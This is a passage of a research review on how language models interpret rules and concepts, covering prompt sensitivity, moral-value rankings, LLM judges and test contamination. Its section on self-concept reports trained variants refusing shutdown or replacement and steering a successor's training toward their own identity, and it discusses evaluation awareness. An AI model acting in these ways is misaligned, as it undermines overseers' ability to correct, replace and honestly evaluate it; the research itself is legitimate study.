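In a 2023 study led by Flanagan, participants who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to a rule's purpose, and those who had to wait 15 seconds gave more weight to its literal wording. Nunes and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models by adding a reminder after each case, either that the participant had only four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds.

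The reminder did not change how much time the models had, because they answered with a single token, which takes the same computation to produce whatever the prompt says about seconds. The researchers argue that a system that had mastered the concept of a rule should therefore ignore the reminder, while one that had memorised the human results should copy them. The eight models did neither consistently.

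| Models | What changed when the prompt called for 15 seconds' reflection instead of a quick answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B | Nothing detectable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus | More often said that breaking only the letter broke the rule, as people do; did not follow people on purpose |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | Gave more weight to the letter and less to purpose, as people do |
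| GPT-5 Mini, Qwen 3 | Gave more weight to purpose, the reverse of people |

Some of the changes were large. When someone had broken only the letter of a rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro said they had broken the rule in 54% of cases under the four-second reminder and 70% under the 15-second one. In the newer models, however, the effect of the reminder often disappeared when the researchers analyzed each prompt and scale separately, though the effects of letter and purpose never did.

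### What more computation changed

Reasoning models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers often let users set how much of this reasoning a model does. The last experiment used that setting to vary the computation itself. It covered five models available by early July 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model GPT-OSS 120B. Each model gave 60 sets of answers at low, medium and high effort, and the prompts did not mention time.

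Three of the five models showed no detectable change as reasoning effort rose. Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to the letter of the rule, whose effect fell from 0.79 to 0.69, where 1 would mean that the letter alone decided every answer. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort than at medium or high. Nunes and colleagues conclude that models mostly apply rules fluently, without needing to work out the answer.

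Sonnet's result is the more interesting one for forecasting, because it moved away from the letter of the rule, while people who had longer to respond moved towards it. A successor will probably do far more computation per decision than any of these models did, and the human pattern would be a poor guide to how that affects its decisions. The other three models showed no detectable change, which is mildly reassuring, but 60 runs per setting could easily miss a small drift. The cases are also so short and simple that the models may have had little to work out.

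The researchers also read a small sample of the written reasoning. It tended to rely on the letter of the rule even in cases where someone had defeated only the rule's purpose, and few passages mentioned the purpose at all. Yet purpose clearly affected the answers. This check was exploratory, but it suggests caution about inferring a model's interpretation from the reasons it writes.

### Do the results amount to conceptual competence?

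Nunes and colleagues conclude that at least some models have a "conceptual competence" in applying rules, which they distinguish from a memory for published examples. They say this competence requires answers to respond to relevant differences but not to irrelevant ones.

The models did well on the first requirement. All 13 responded to both the letter and the purpose of a rule. Eight of them also rated the new cases and responded to both there, and the four newer models among those eight still did so under several prompts and a reversed scale. The paper's clearest test of the second requirement is the reminders about time, and six of the eight models failed it. The two that passed were from the older group.

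Nunes and colleagues respond by separating competence from agreement with people, so that a model which ignores the reminder counts as competent even though people respond to it. They add that a model cannot simply have memorised the human results if its answers shift in a direction that people's don't. That is fair, but evidence against memorisation is not evidence of competence. Given these two arguments, only a model that closely copied the human pattern could have weakened their case. Two of the newer models came close to doing so, and the researchers acknowledge that this raises the worry about memorisation again. They suggest that smaller models may be more prone to it, but the newer models differed from the older ones in generation as well as size, so the data cannot be used to separate the two effects.

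A less damaging explanation is that the models that copied people were role-playing competently. The system prompts described the models as participants in a study, and a model asked to play a participant with four seconds to answer might reasonably answer as a hurried participant would. But the same explanation could apply to every rating in the paper. The models may have been predicting what people would say about Louis and his dog rather than deciding whether to let him in.

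The ratings therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's: today's models can weigh a rule's wording against its purpose when the prompt states both. Each vignette states the purpose in a sentence, and that purpose clearly settles the case. When "Do not end a person's life" is applied to one of two running copies, the wording is unclear and the rule has no purpose that would decide the case.

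### When a model's reading becomes another model's training

A model's verdict that Louis has broken the rule has no effect on him, but models also judge compliance with rules during training, where their verdicts affect the model being trained. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, people write a list of principles. A model criticises and revises replies in light of those principles, and later picks which of two replies better fits a given principle. Developers then train a model on those choices, so the trained model may pick up the judging model's interpretation of a word such as "harm".

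*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement to a legal system without appeal courts. It illustrates the danger with a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out under the same laws, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

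To measure how much models differ, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Claude's published constitution. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, judged whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. At least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% for two of those, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

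These numbers sound worse than they are, because one dissenter among five judges is enough to count as disagreement. If each judge independently had an 87% chance of giving the usual verdict, at least one would dissent about half the time. For that to happen 85% of the time, each judge's chance of giving the usual verdict would have to fall to about 68%, which is serious disagreement for a system that is supposed to supply a training signal.

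He and colleagues then tested whether the judges read rules narrowly or broadly by default. They ran each case with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, and with an instruction to read it broadly. Where the narrow and broad instructions produced opposite verdicts, they checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average, some much more than others.

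The average hides large differences between rules. The judges read "minimize existential risks for humanity" broadly in all such cases, but most of them read a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. It is therefore unsafe to say even of a current model that it reads rules broadly, and anyone forecasting how successors will read rules would have to specify which rule they mean. He and colleagues also point out that using a different model as judge with the same constitution could produce a model that behaves differently.

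A broad reading in this study differs from attention to purpose in the restaurant experiments, although He and colleagues link the two. Considering the purpose of the dog ban extends the rule to the parrot but exempts the service dog. The two studies therefore can't be combined into a single finding about whether models favour purpose.

Instructions about interpretation did make the judges more consistent. He and colleagues took the five rules with the most disagreement, extended the test to 5,000 conversations, and tried 12 interpretive strategies modelled on those that American courts use. They measured disagreement by entropy:

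H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the possible verdicts y,

where p(y) is the share of judges giving verdict y. With two verdicts and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. For all five rules, giving no guidance produced the highest average entropy or close to it. Almost any strategy helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

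The judges disagreed less about the other 51 rules, and He and colleagues did not test whether the strategies reduced that disagreement. Agreement is also easier to achieve than a good interpretation, since five judges told to read a rule narrowly will tend to agree on a narrow reading whether or not it suits the rule. The result still matters for forecasting because, if a sentence of guidance can change how a model reads a rule, a successor's readings will depend partly on the guidance its judges received, and a study of unguided models won't capture that effect.

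### Asking a model which copy is "me"

Most of the disagreement among those judges was probably about vague wording, or about whether a rule applied to an ordinary chat. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, instead studied the concept of self, which can refer to several separate things in a language model. When a person says "I", the body, the stream of experience, the character and the goals all belong to one individual. A language model's parameters can run on many machines at once, each running process can end while the parameters survive, and a different model can pursue the same goal. Deleting a set of parameters might destroy the model, leave it untouched or do something in between, depending on what "I" refers to.

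Hao and Ho took five open models (gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B) and trained five variants of each. Each variant learned a different meaning of "I": the model's parameters ("weights"), the current running process ("instance"), the whole series of related models ("family"), the model's objective ("goal") or its stable preferences. For each meaning, they used 1,200 training questions and answers about what the model is and when it would cease to exist. A separate model checked that none of the answers expressed a wish, a preference or a value judgement.

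The researchers then described another deployment of the model, running separately with the same parameters, memories, objective and preferences. They asked whether that deployment was the model itself or a different individual. In a further scenario, the model had to approve or decline a plan to shut down its current deployment, delete its parameters and hand its work to either the identical deployment or an unrelated model. The table gives averages over the five models.

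| Trained meaning of "I" | Calls the identical deployment itself | Approves an identical substitute | Approves an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The answers in the first column follow almost directly from the training. A model taught that anything with the same parameters is itself should recognise an identical deployment as itself, so the 70% figure mainly shows that the training worked imperfectly. The choices about substitution go beyond the training, which never mentioned what to approve. A variant that identifies with its parameters mostly accepts shutdown if the same parameters still exist elsewhere, and mostly refuses if they don't. How a model interprets the concept therefore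 affects its choices in new situations, or at least its stated choices.

Hao and Ho also report that each variant became more likely than the original model to refuse an operation that would end whatever it identified with. Their results for individual models support this less well than their headline figures do. Averaged over the five models, refusals to delete the parameters rose from 53% to 71% after training on "weights", refusals to end the process from 29% to 62% after training on "instance", and refusals to retire the model series from 39% to 82% after training on "family". But refusals to replace the objective stayed at 69% after training on "goal", and refusals to replace the preferences fell from 97% to 91% in the matching variant. The paper gives rises of 8 and 24 percentage points for those two. Its figures are close to the gap between each variant and the other four variants,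 not between each variant and the original model. That gap does show that the variants differ from each other in the expected way.

The trained variants severely limit what the study can show about successors. Hao and Ho chose a way of resolving "I" and trained the variants to use it, so the experiment shows what follows once a model has a given resolution. To forecast how successors will behave, we need to know which resolution a model would reach by itself, and only the original models are evidence on that. Nearly all of them called the identical deployment a different individual, but they differed widely on whether to accept it as a substitute. Gemma approved an identical substitute every time, Qwen in 83% of its decisions and Muse in 16%. gpt-oss reached a decision in 20 of 64 runs and declined in all of them. An original model's answer of "not me" is therefore almost no help in predicting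 whether it will object to being replaced.

In the scenario closest to the case of a successor, the model was preparing training examples for the model that would follow it. The examples came in six equal groups, each with a different meaning of "I"; the sixth defined it as the parameters together with the tools the model uses. The model could keep this mixture or raise one group to half of the total. Trained variants raised the group that matched their own meaning in 67% to 88% of responses. If models did the same when they actually controlled the training data, an interpretation that entered one generation by accident could spread to later ones.

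The original models' answers were inconsistent here too. Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma most often favoured the group that defines the self by its goal. On that definition, an identical deployment with the same objective would be the same self, but these models had just denied that it was. They may have favoured the group because they expected goal-based examples to make a more useful successor.

In another scenario, variants trained on "family", "goal" or "preferences" chose to train the successor as a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of responses, compared with 4% for the original models. The scenario leaves the configuration to the model and contains no instruction against this choice, although Hao and Ho describe it as going against the operator's instruction. All of these results are multiple-choice answers about imagined situations. Hao and Ho also trained each variant only once,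 so nobody knows how much the results would change with a different random start.

### Cases people can already judge

Whether a skateboard is a vehicle is a hard case because the concept of a vehicle has a blurred edge. Skateboards are somewhat like cars, and a town council can draw the line wherever it likes. The case of the copied person is hard for a different reason, which is that a concept splits. We could know every fact about both copies and still not know whether either is the original. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), which discusses a similar case, suggests that if humans reproduced by dividing in two, they would presumably have developed language to deal with this.

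The service dog case is a kind of split, because the letter of the rule conflicts with its purpose. But people have had centuries of practice with exceptions to rules, and most restaurant owners would know what to do about Louis. Nunes and colleagues need cases that people can judge, because they compare the models' answers with those of 115 people. He and colleagues don't need human answers, because they measure only whether the judges agree, but their cases are ordinary conversations and their rules use everyday words like "harmful" and "ethical". Hao and Ho go beyond everyday practice, but only to distinctions that philosophers had already drawn and that the researchers could explain in a sentence.

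These experiments mostly measure how well models use concepts that people already share, in cases people can already judge. This is useful to know, because a model that couldn't do this would be unlikely to handle anything harder. But a model could succeed on the case of the service dog in the restaurant with any of the six resolutions of "a person's life", because that case doesn't require choosing between them.

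Models with deliberately outdated knowledge might let researchers test genuine splits. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with about 7 billion parameters entirely on English text from 1700 to 1913. Its training text describes death only as people understood it before mechanical ventilators. A researcher could describe a ventilated patient to the model in the language of the time and see which fragment of "death" it keeps, then repeat this for other concepts that later technology split. The results would give a rough estimate of r.

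Luo and colleagues built the model for historical research and tested it on language understanding and dated events, so this experiment would be a new use for it. The model is weak by current standards and might not follow a complicated scenario. It scores 43% on a set of easy science questions, while a modern model about half its size scores 77%. It may also have learned some facts from after its cut-off date, as did another historical model, which could name the American president of 1936 despite a cut-off of 1930. The researcher would still have to draw the distinction for the model, whereas a successor might draw it before any human does.

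## Tests that change the wording of the question

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it approves of deleting one copy of the copied person, then whether it opposes the deletion, and it answers no both times. Together, the answers suggest only that the model tends to answer no to questions of this form, though either one alone would have seemed to show how it interprets "a person's life".

A model's answer can change because of features of the question that should not matter, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. A model predicts its reply from the whole prompt, so anything in the prompt can affect the result, including the order of the options and whether they are labelled with letters or numbers. The model may also favour some answer tokens whatever the question is. If reversing the options reverses the reply, a forecaster has evidence for two opposite dispositions and no obvious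 reason to prefer either.

Much of the early evidence came from tests of ability. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting choices alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. Another 2024 study found that slightly reordering the answers moved models by up to eight places in the rankings on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a third study, which covered 20 models and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which ones performed best. Those models are now several generations old, and newer work examines exactly what changes in wording affect.

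### Taking a yes or no apart

A model that answers "yes" to "do you approve?" endorses the proposal, uses the word "yes", and picks the position of "yes" on the page, all at the same time. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these by putting 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule. The models ran in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings and answered about 1.35 million questions.

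Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the rule-breaking course when "yes" is the answer that endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1, and bias = p₊ − p₋.

Stance and bias both range from −1 to 1. A model that endorses the course 90% of the time in the first form and 70% in the second has a stance of 0.6 and a bias of 0.2. If the figures are 10% and 90%, the stance is zero and the bias is −0.8, so anyone who used only one form of the question would have wrongly concluded that the model strongly favored or opposed the course.

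Huang asked each pair of questions with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two biases gives the pull of the word, and half their difference gives the pull of the position. The word and the verdict still go together in this design, so Huang added a version with neutral labels such as A and B, varying which label stood for which verdict. Any pull that remains after balancing labels and positions is a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes, which Huang calls verdict attachment. These are three configurations with reasoning switched off:

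| Model | Yes-no bias, "yes" printed first | Due to the word | Due to the position | Verdict attachment, neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

Negative figures mean a pull towards "no" and towards the option printed last. Sonnet's bias would still be −0.49 with "no" printed first, because the word has a stronger pull than the position. Huang flags both Claude rows because they rest on fewer usable replies than planned. Luna would pass the usual check of asking the question both ways, yet it has the largest verdict attachment of any configuration. The attachment reappeared with every other set of labels Huang tried.

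These pulls matter most where a model is undecided. Huang fits the probabilities with

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, m is the strength of the pull, s is how gradually the model's choices change as its stance changes, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Take m and s both as 0.2. If θ is 0.8, the two forms of the question give 99% and 95%, and nobody would notice the bias. If θ is 0, they give 73% and 27%. A model could therefore look robust on a set of easy cases and still have a large bias. Concepts that have come apart are likely to produce cases near θ = 0, so the bias would be worst in the cases a forecaster most wants to know about.

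Huang also found evidence that models hold a stance despite the biases. Models rated each course of action on scales that differed in range, direction and wording, and their stances varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between versions. When models instead stated a decision in their own words and other models classified their answers, the classifications correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87. Clear cases account for much of that correlation, as in the rule experiments of Nunes and colleagues. Still, it fits with their finding that a rule's letter and purpose still mattered when the prompt and the scale changed. At least for familiar dilemmas, it seems researchers can often take the first step from a study to a prediction if they don't rely on one yes-or-no question.

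### What averaging over prompts can fix

If the effects of wording are noise, asking about each case in several ways will average them out. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that Cronbach helped to develop, shows how much this helps. Suppose a study scores each of many cases by how broadly a model reads a rule in it. The reliability of those scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between cases, is

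item variance / (item variance + item-by-prompt variance / number of prompts + residual variance / number of calls).

Item variance measures how much the cases really differ. Item-by-prompt variance measures how much a change of wording shifts the scores of some cases more than others. Residual variance is the variation that remains when a researcher repeats the same question. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines a coefficient of this kind for scores averaged over prompts and models.

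If all three variances equal 1 and the researcher makes 20 calls per case, using a single prompt gives a reliability of 1 / (1 + 1 + 1/20), or about 0.49. Making two calls on each of ten prompts gives 1 / (1 + 1/10 + 1/20), or about 0.87. With a single prompt, reliability would never pass 0.50, however many calls the researcher made. Using ten prompts also raises the highest correlation the scores could have with anything else, which is the square root of their reliability, from about 0.70 to 0.93.

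This formula concerns differences between cases. A wording that makes a model equally more permissive about every case does not change these differences, but a forecast that successors will refuse a deletion also depends on the overall level of permissiveness. Adding a fourth variance of 1 for such shared shifts, also divided by the number of prompts, lowers the two results to 0.33 and 0.80.

Real wording effects can be much smaller than in this example. When Messing had language models judge whether chatbot replies were safe, the choice of judge accounted for about 44% of the variance in the overall estimate, and wording by itself for less than 0.5%. Another 12% came from judges responding differently to the same change of wording. On MMLU, four versions of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. But most of the safety items were clear-cut, and MMLU questions have correct answers,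 so these results are weak evidence about cases where a model has no clear preference between answers. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance comes from before spending the budget.

### Instructions that change the question

Averaging makes sense only if all the prompts are versions of the same question. Messing therefore requires every version to have the same task, scoring criteria and answer format. The results in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) show why this matters.

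Choi and colleagues collected 307 dilemmas with two options each and added two alternatives, a compromise and an option that reframes the conflict. In the dilemma about a copied person, the compromise might be to suspend and store one copy, and the reframing to let the copies settle the matter between themselves. The main experiment asked models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. The researchers then gave 12 models four other versions of the instructions.

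| Criteria in the instructions | Choices that went beyond the original two options (average of 12 models) |
|---|---|
| None (neutral version) | 49% |
| Ethics | 52% |
| Ethics and feasibility | 57% |
| Ethics, feasibility and conflict resolution (main experiment) | 58% |
| Emphasis on conflict resolution | 60% |

All 12 models chose the added alternatives more often when the wording emphasised conflict resolution than when it was neutral. The increase ranged from 3.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. Naming ethics alone raised the rate in seven models and lowered it in five, which suggests that the models do not all interpret "ethical" as favouring the same kind of option.

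These shifts are hardly errors, since a model asked to help resolve a conflict should look for options that resolve it. The average of the five rows is about 55%, but it isn't the answer to any of the five questions, and adding more prompts would not bring it closer to a true value. For the copied person, instructions that mention consent may lead a model to a different part of the concept than instructions that mention suffering. The model may have no single disposition that we could project onto a successor.

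The wording of the options may matter even more. GPT-5 wrote some of the added alternatives and people wrote the rest. The 15 models in the main experiment chose the added alternatives in 82% of cases when GPT-5 had written them and 41% when people had. Human participants chose the two sets at nearly the same rate (62% and 60%). The two sets belonged to different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues do not claim that authorship caused the gap. If it did, the effect would matter for successors because earlier models will write much of the successors' training data.

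Even an apparently neutral prompt can impose a context. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between pairs of countries or outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Earlier researchers had adopted forced choices like these partly because questionnaire answers proved fragile, but changing the task still shifted preferences far more than paraphrasing did. The exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. The question without context produced its own pattern of judgements, not an average of the others. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how assertive framing sways models' answers about African-language content, found effects of between 20 and 42 percentage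 points depending on the wording, and treats wording as part of what the test measures.

In these cases, a forecaster can still project how a model's reading varies with its instructions. The reweighting formula would then apply, with the kind of instruction as z. To use it, the forecaster would need to know what mix of instructions successors will receive and have some assurance that they will respond to each kind as today's models do, and nobody has either yet.

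### Whether models rank moral values

If a model weighs moral values against each other, its choices should fit some ranking of them. A model that judges betraying an ally worse than disrespecting a leader, and disrespecting a leader worse than desecrating a temple, should also judge the betrayal worse than the desecration. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for this property, called transitivity.

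Wasson and colleagues used short descriptions of violations of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The models judged which of two violations was worse for all 21 pairs of principles, at six levels of severity and with the two descriptions in both orders. That made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first token, so they did not need to repeat the questions.

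In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking weakly, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked violation at least half the time. It did so with at least 90% probability for every pair in only eight sets. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings, a looser account in which the model draws on several rankings and uses a different one each time.

Reversing the order of the descriptions changed either the ranking or the way the choices failed to form a ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, physical care fell from first place to second-last in Grok's ranking. Averaging each model's 12 sets hid these changes and made four of the five models appear to share nearly the same ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets.

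In an invented example, a model judges A worse than B 45% of the time in one set, B worse than C 90% and A worse than C 90%, which gives the ranking B, A, C from worst to least bad. In a second set, the figures for the same comparisons are 90%, 45% and 90%, which gives A, C, B. The averages are 67.5%, 67.5% and 90%, which give the ranking A, B, C, found in neither set.

These results are less bad than they look. If a model's leaning in each of the 21 pairs were random, only about one set in 400 would be transitive (7!/2²¹), far fewer than the 36 out of 60 observed. A full ranking of seven principles is also fragile, because reversing one near-tie is enough to change it. The models answered without reasoning, and Huang found that reasoning often reduces the influence of words and positions, though not in every model. However, transitive choices need not reflect moral values. If every pair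 listed the principles in the same fixed sequence, a model that always picked the first description would produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the order would reverse that ranking. Grok's reversal comes close to this pattern.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives more support to the idea of several rankings. Seven open models chose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Even with the prompt and the order fixed, their choices were more inconsistent than random noise around one ranking could explain. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single one. This is compatible with the mostly negative result of Wasson and colleagues, since a mixture can predict better than one ranking without fitting exactly.

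The number of rankings varied widely among models. In the car dilemmas, the choices of Gemma 4 31B looked like they came from one ranking, and those of DeepSeek-R1 14B from a blend of nearly five. When a model blends rankings, its average over many calls can be stable even while individual users get opposite answers. A successor deciding whether to delete a copy will act on one of those answers, not the average.

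### People change their answers too

People's moral judgements also change depending on how a case is presented. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several influences that psychologists have found, including how a question frames the outcome and how emotionally vivid the case is. Nobody concludes from this that people have no values, so it would be unfair to conclude it about models. Huang cites earlier work in which models' yes-no bias was much larger than human framing effects, while Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether wording affects models more than it affects people.

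The reply is a good answer to anybody who treats every inconsistency as proof that a model has no dispositions, but it is much less useful for forecasting. A survey researcher who finds an order effect in one group of people can expect something similar in the next group, because both groups are human. Researchers can't assume this kind of similarity between models, even within one product line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias against the word "yes", while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest bias towards it of any configuration Huang tested.

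### Whether more capable models are steadier

Some recent models rarely change their answers when a question changes slightly. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five model families kept the same verdict in 90% to 100% of paraphrase pairs, though there were only ten pairs. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), reordering the options mostly had little effect, but it shifted gpt-5-mini's answers by up to 23 points. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training cut order-related reversals from 14.3% to 6.6%.

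Size alone is a poor predictor of how much a question's wording or format affects a model. *Promptception* (2025), which tested models that process images as well as text, found that a model with 1 billion parameters was highly sensitive to wording, but models with 8 and 38 billion were about equally sensitive. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), accuracy varied less across formats for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one (2.6 points versus 7.1), but more for the larger Gemma model (5.9 versus 3.9). Huang found that biases did not consistently rise or fall with model size or release date.

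*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas about self-driving cars. Larger models came closer to average human preferences and deviated less from the overall trend. The smaller deviations show that larger models of similar size differ less from one another, but a model could fit the trend exactly and still change its answers whenever a question was reworded.

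Trhlik and colleagues found that the smallest of their five models, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least affected by the writing task, with significant shifts in 15 of 60 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most affected, with 33. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result makes sense because a model that understands its instructions better can respond to more of what is in them. If the pattern holds, a successor's reading of a rule would depend heavily on who writes its instructions, and averaging over prompts would not remove that dependence.

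## Tests for whether the model recognises the experiment

A model can give the same answer under every wording because the case was in its training text. In the trolley problem, which philosophers have argued over since the 1960s, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people say that the bystander may divert it, and a great deal of text on the web reports this answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* avoids trolley and lifeboat problems for this reason. If a model answers "divert" to ten versions of the story, those answers don't show whether it is weighing lives or repeating its training text.

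Contamination means that a model's training data contains the test material or its published results. Even without contamination, two related problems could distort a study of hard cases in different ways. One is paradigm recognition, where the model identifies the known experiment behind a scenario, even if the scenario is newly worded. The other is evaluation awareness, where the model can tell that it is being tested, whether or not it can tell what for.

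| What the model has | The trolley problem | "No vehicles in the park" |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | Completes the familiar story and misses a changed detail, such as that the five people are already dead | Gives the stock answer about the army truck, even if the notice now exempts memorials |
| Memorised results | Gives the majority answer from published surveys | Reproduces the average ratings from a published experiment |
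| Paradigm recognition | Treats a story about a falling aeroplane as a trolley problem and answers accordingly | Identifies a conflict between letter and purpose in a story about dogs, and answers as people do in such studies |
| Evaluation awareness | Picks the answer that a grader would find safest | Applies the ban more carefully than it would if it controlled the park gate |

Rewriting the story prevents the model from relying on memorised items, and usually on memorised results too, since nobody has published answers to the new version. But the model may still recognise the paradigm and work out the expected answer. The new vignettes by Nunes and colleagues, in which a parrot replaced a monkey, have this weakness. Even when a case is completely original, the model can show evaluation awareness if the prompt looks like a test.

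### Textbook experiments and invented copies

Classic psychology experiments are useful for separating these problems because descriptions of them and their results are common in training data. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran five of them on language models, each in a textbook version and an invented version that kept the structure but replaced the content. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, for example, people say which line matches a reference line after several actors have given the same wrong answer. Bose's textbook version gave the model a line-matching task with five scripted wrong answers above it, and the invented version used made-up strings of symbols. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the experiment or presented the task as routine work.

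The table shows the results for four of the experiments on gpt-oss-120B, the only model that took all five.

| Effect and measure | People | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: share of answers that follow the group's error | 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring: how far estimates move towards a number mentioned first (1 = all the way) | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
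| Framing: extra preference for a safe option when the prompt describes gains instead of losses | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost: extra willingness to continue a failing project because of past spending | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the model followed the group in 83% of textbook trials, more than twice the human rate. It sometimes stated the correct answer before overriding it. The model never followed the group when the prompt left out the name. A researcher who ran only the named version would have reported that the model was strikingly conformist. Bose points out that the name may have worked as an instruction, so the result does not prove recognition.

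Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, conformed in less than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt also included a sentence describing the model as warm, cooperative and attached to group harmony, the larger one conformed in 46% of named textbook trials but only 4% of invented ones, as we would expect if it was recalling the specific experiment. With the same description, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 97% of textbook trials and 86% of invented ones, which Bose takes as consistent with a more general mechanism. But without the description those rates were 83% and 39%, so the case for a general mechanism depends heavily on that sentence.

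The framing result is more worrying for anyone who relies on invented content, because the effect was larger in the invented version than in the textbook one. If the model had been reciting the textbook figure, the textbook version would have shown the larger effect. Bose suggests that the model may have learned that framing experiments should produce a gap between gain and loss framings, and applied this to new material. If so, replacing an experiment's content does not stop the model from recognising the paradigm. But each version used only one scenario, so the difference may come from those two stories.

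Anchoring experiments show another weakness of invented content, which can remove the model's relevant knowledge along with its memory of the experiment. The model ignored the anchor on general-knowledge questions but practically repeated it on questions about invented goods. The anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity, so using it was arguably reasonable, even though the result looks like an enormous bias.

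The zeros for unnamed textbook tasks are mildly reassuring. In the conformity and framing experiments, either gpt-oss-120B did not recognise the task or recognition made no difference to its answers. Bose did not test which explanation was right, or try a false label, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study. A false label would help show whether the model responds to the name or to the task itself.

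The fifth experiment tested whether the model favoured its own group when the groups were based on an arbitrary criterion. The model often refused to divide points between the groups. With the textbook groups, it refused in 14% of unnamed trials and 24% of named ones. With invented groups, it refused in 19% of unnamed trials and 10% of named ones. Giving it either of two personalities cut refusals to below 5%. Refusals therefore removed different shares of trials from each condition, so the favouritism scores cannot safely be compared. Bose's software nearly hid the refusals by counting them as formatting errors, because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes.

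Two further designs failed. One tested reciprocity, people's tendency to grant a request from someone who has done them a favour. A model given an agreeable personality always complied and one given a sceptical personality almost never did, whether or not they had received a favour. Without a personality, the direction of the effect changed between versions. The other design tested false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinions. Bose compared the model's estimates with the actual share among repeated runs of the same model. Nearly all of those runs gave the same opinion, so the model seemed to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points. A study of the copied person would make the same mistake if it asked a model how many others would object to the deletion and checked the estimate against more runs of that model.

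### Recognising a study without reproducing it

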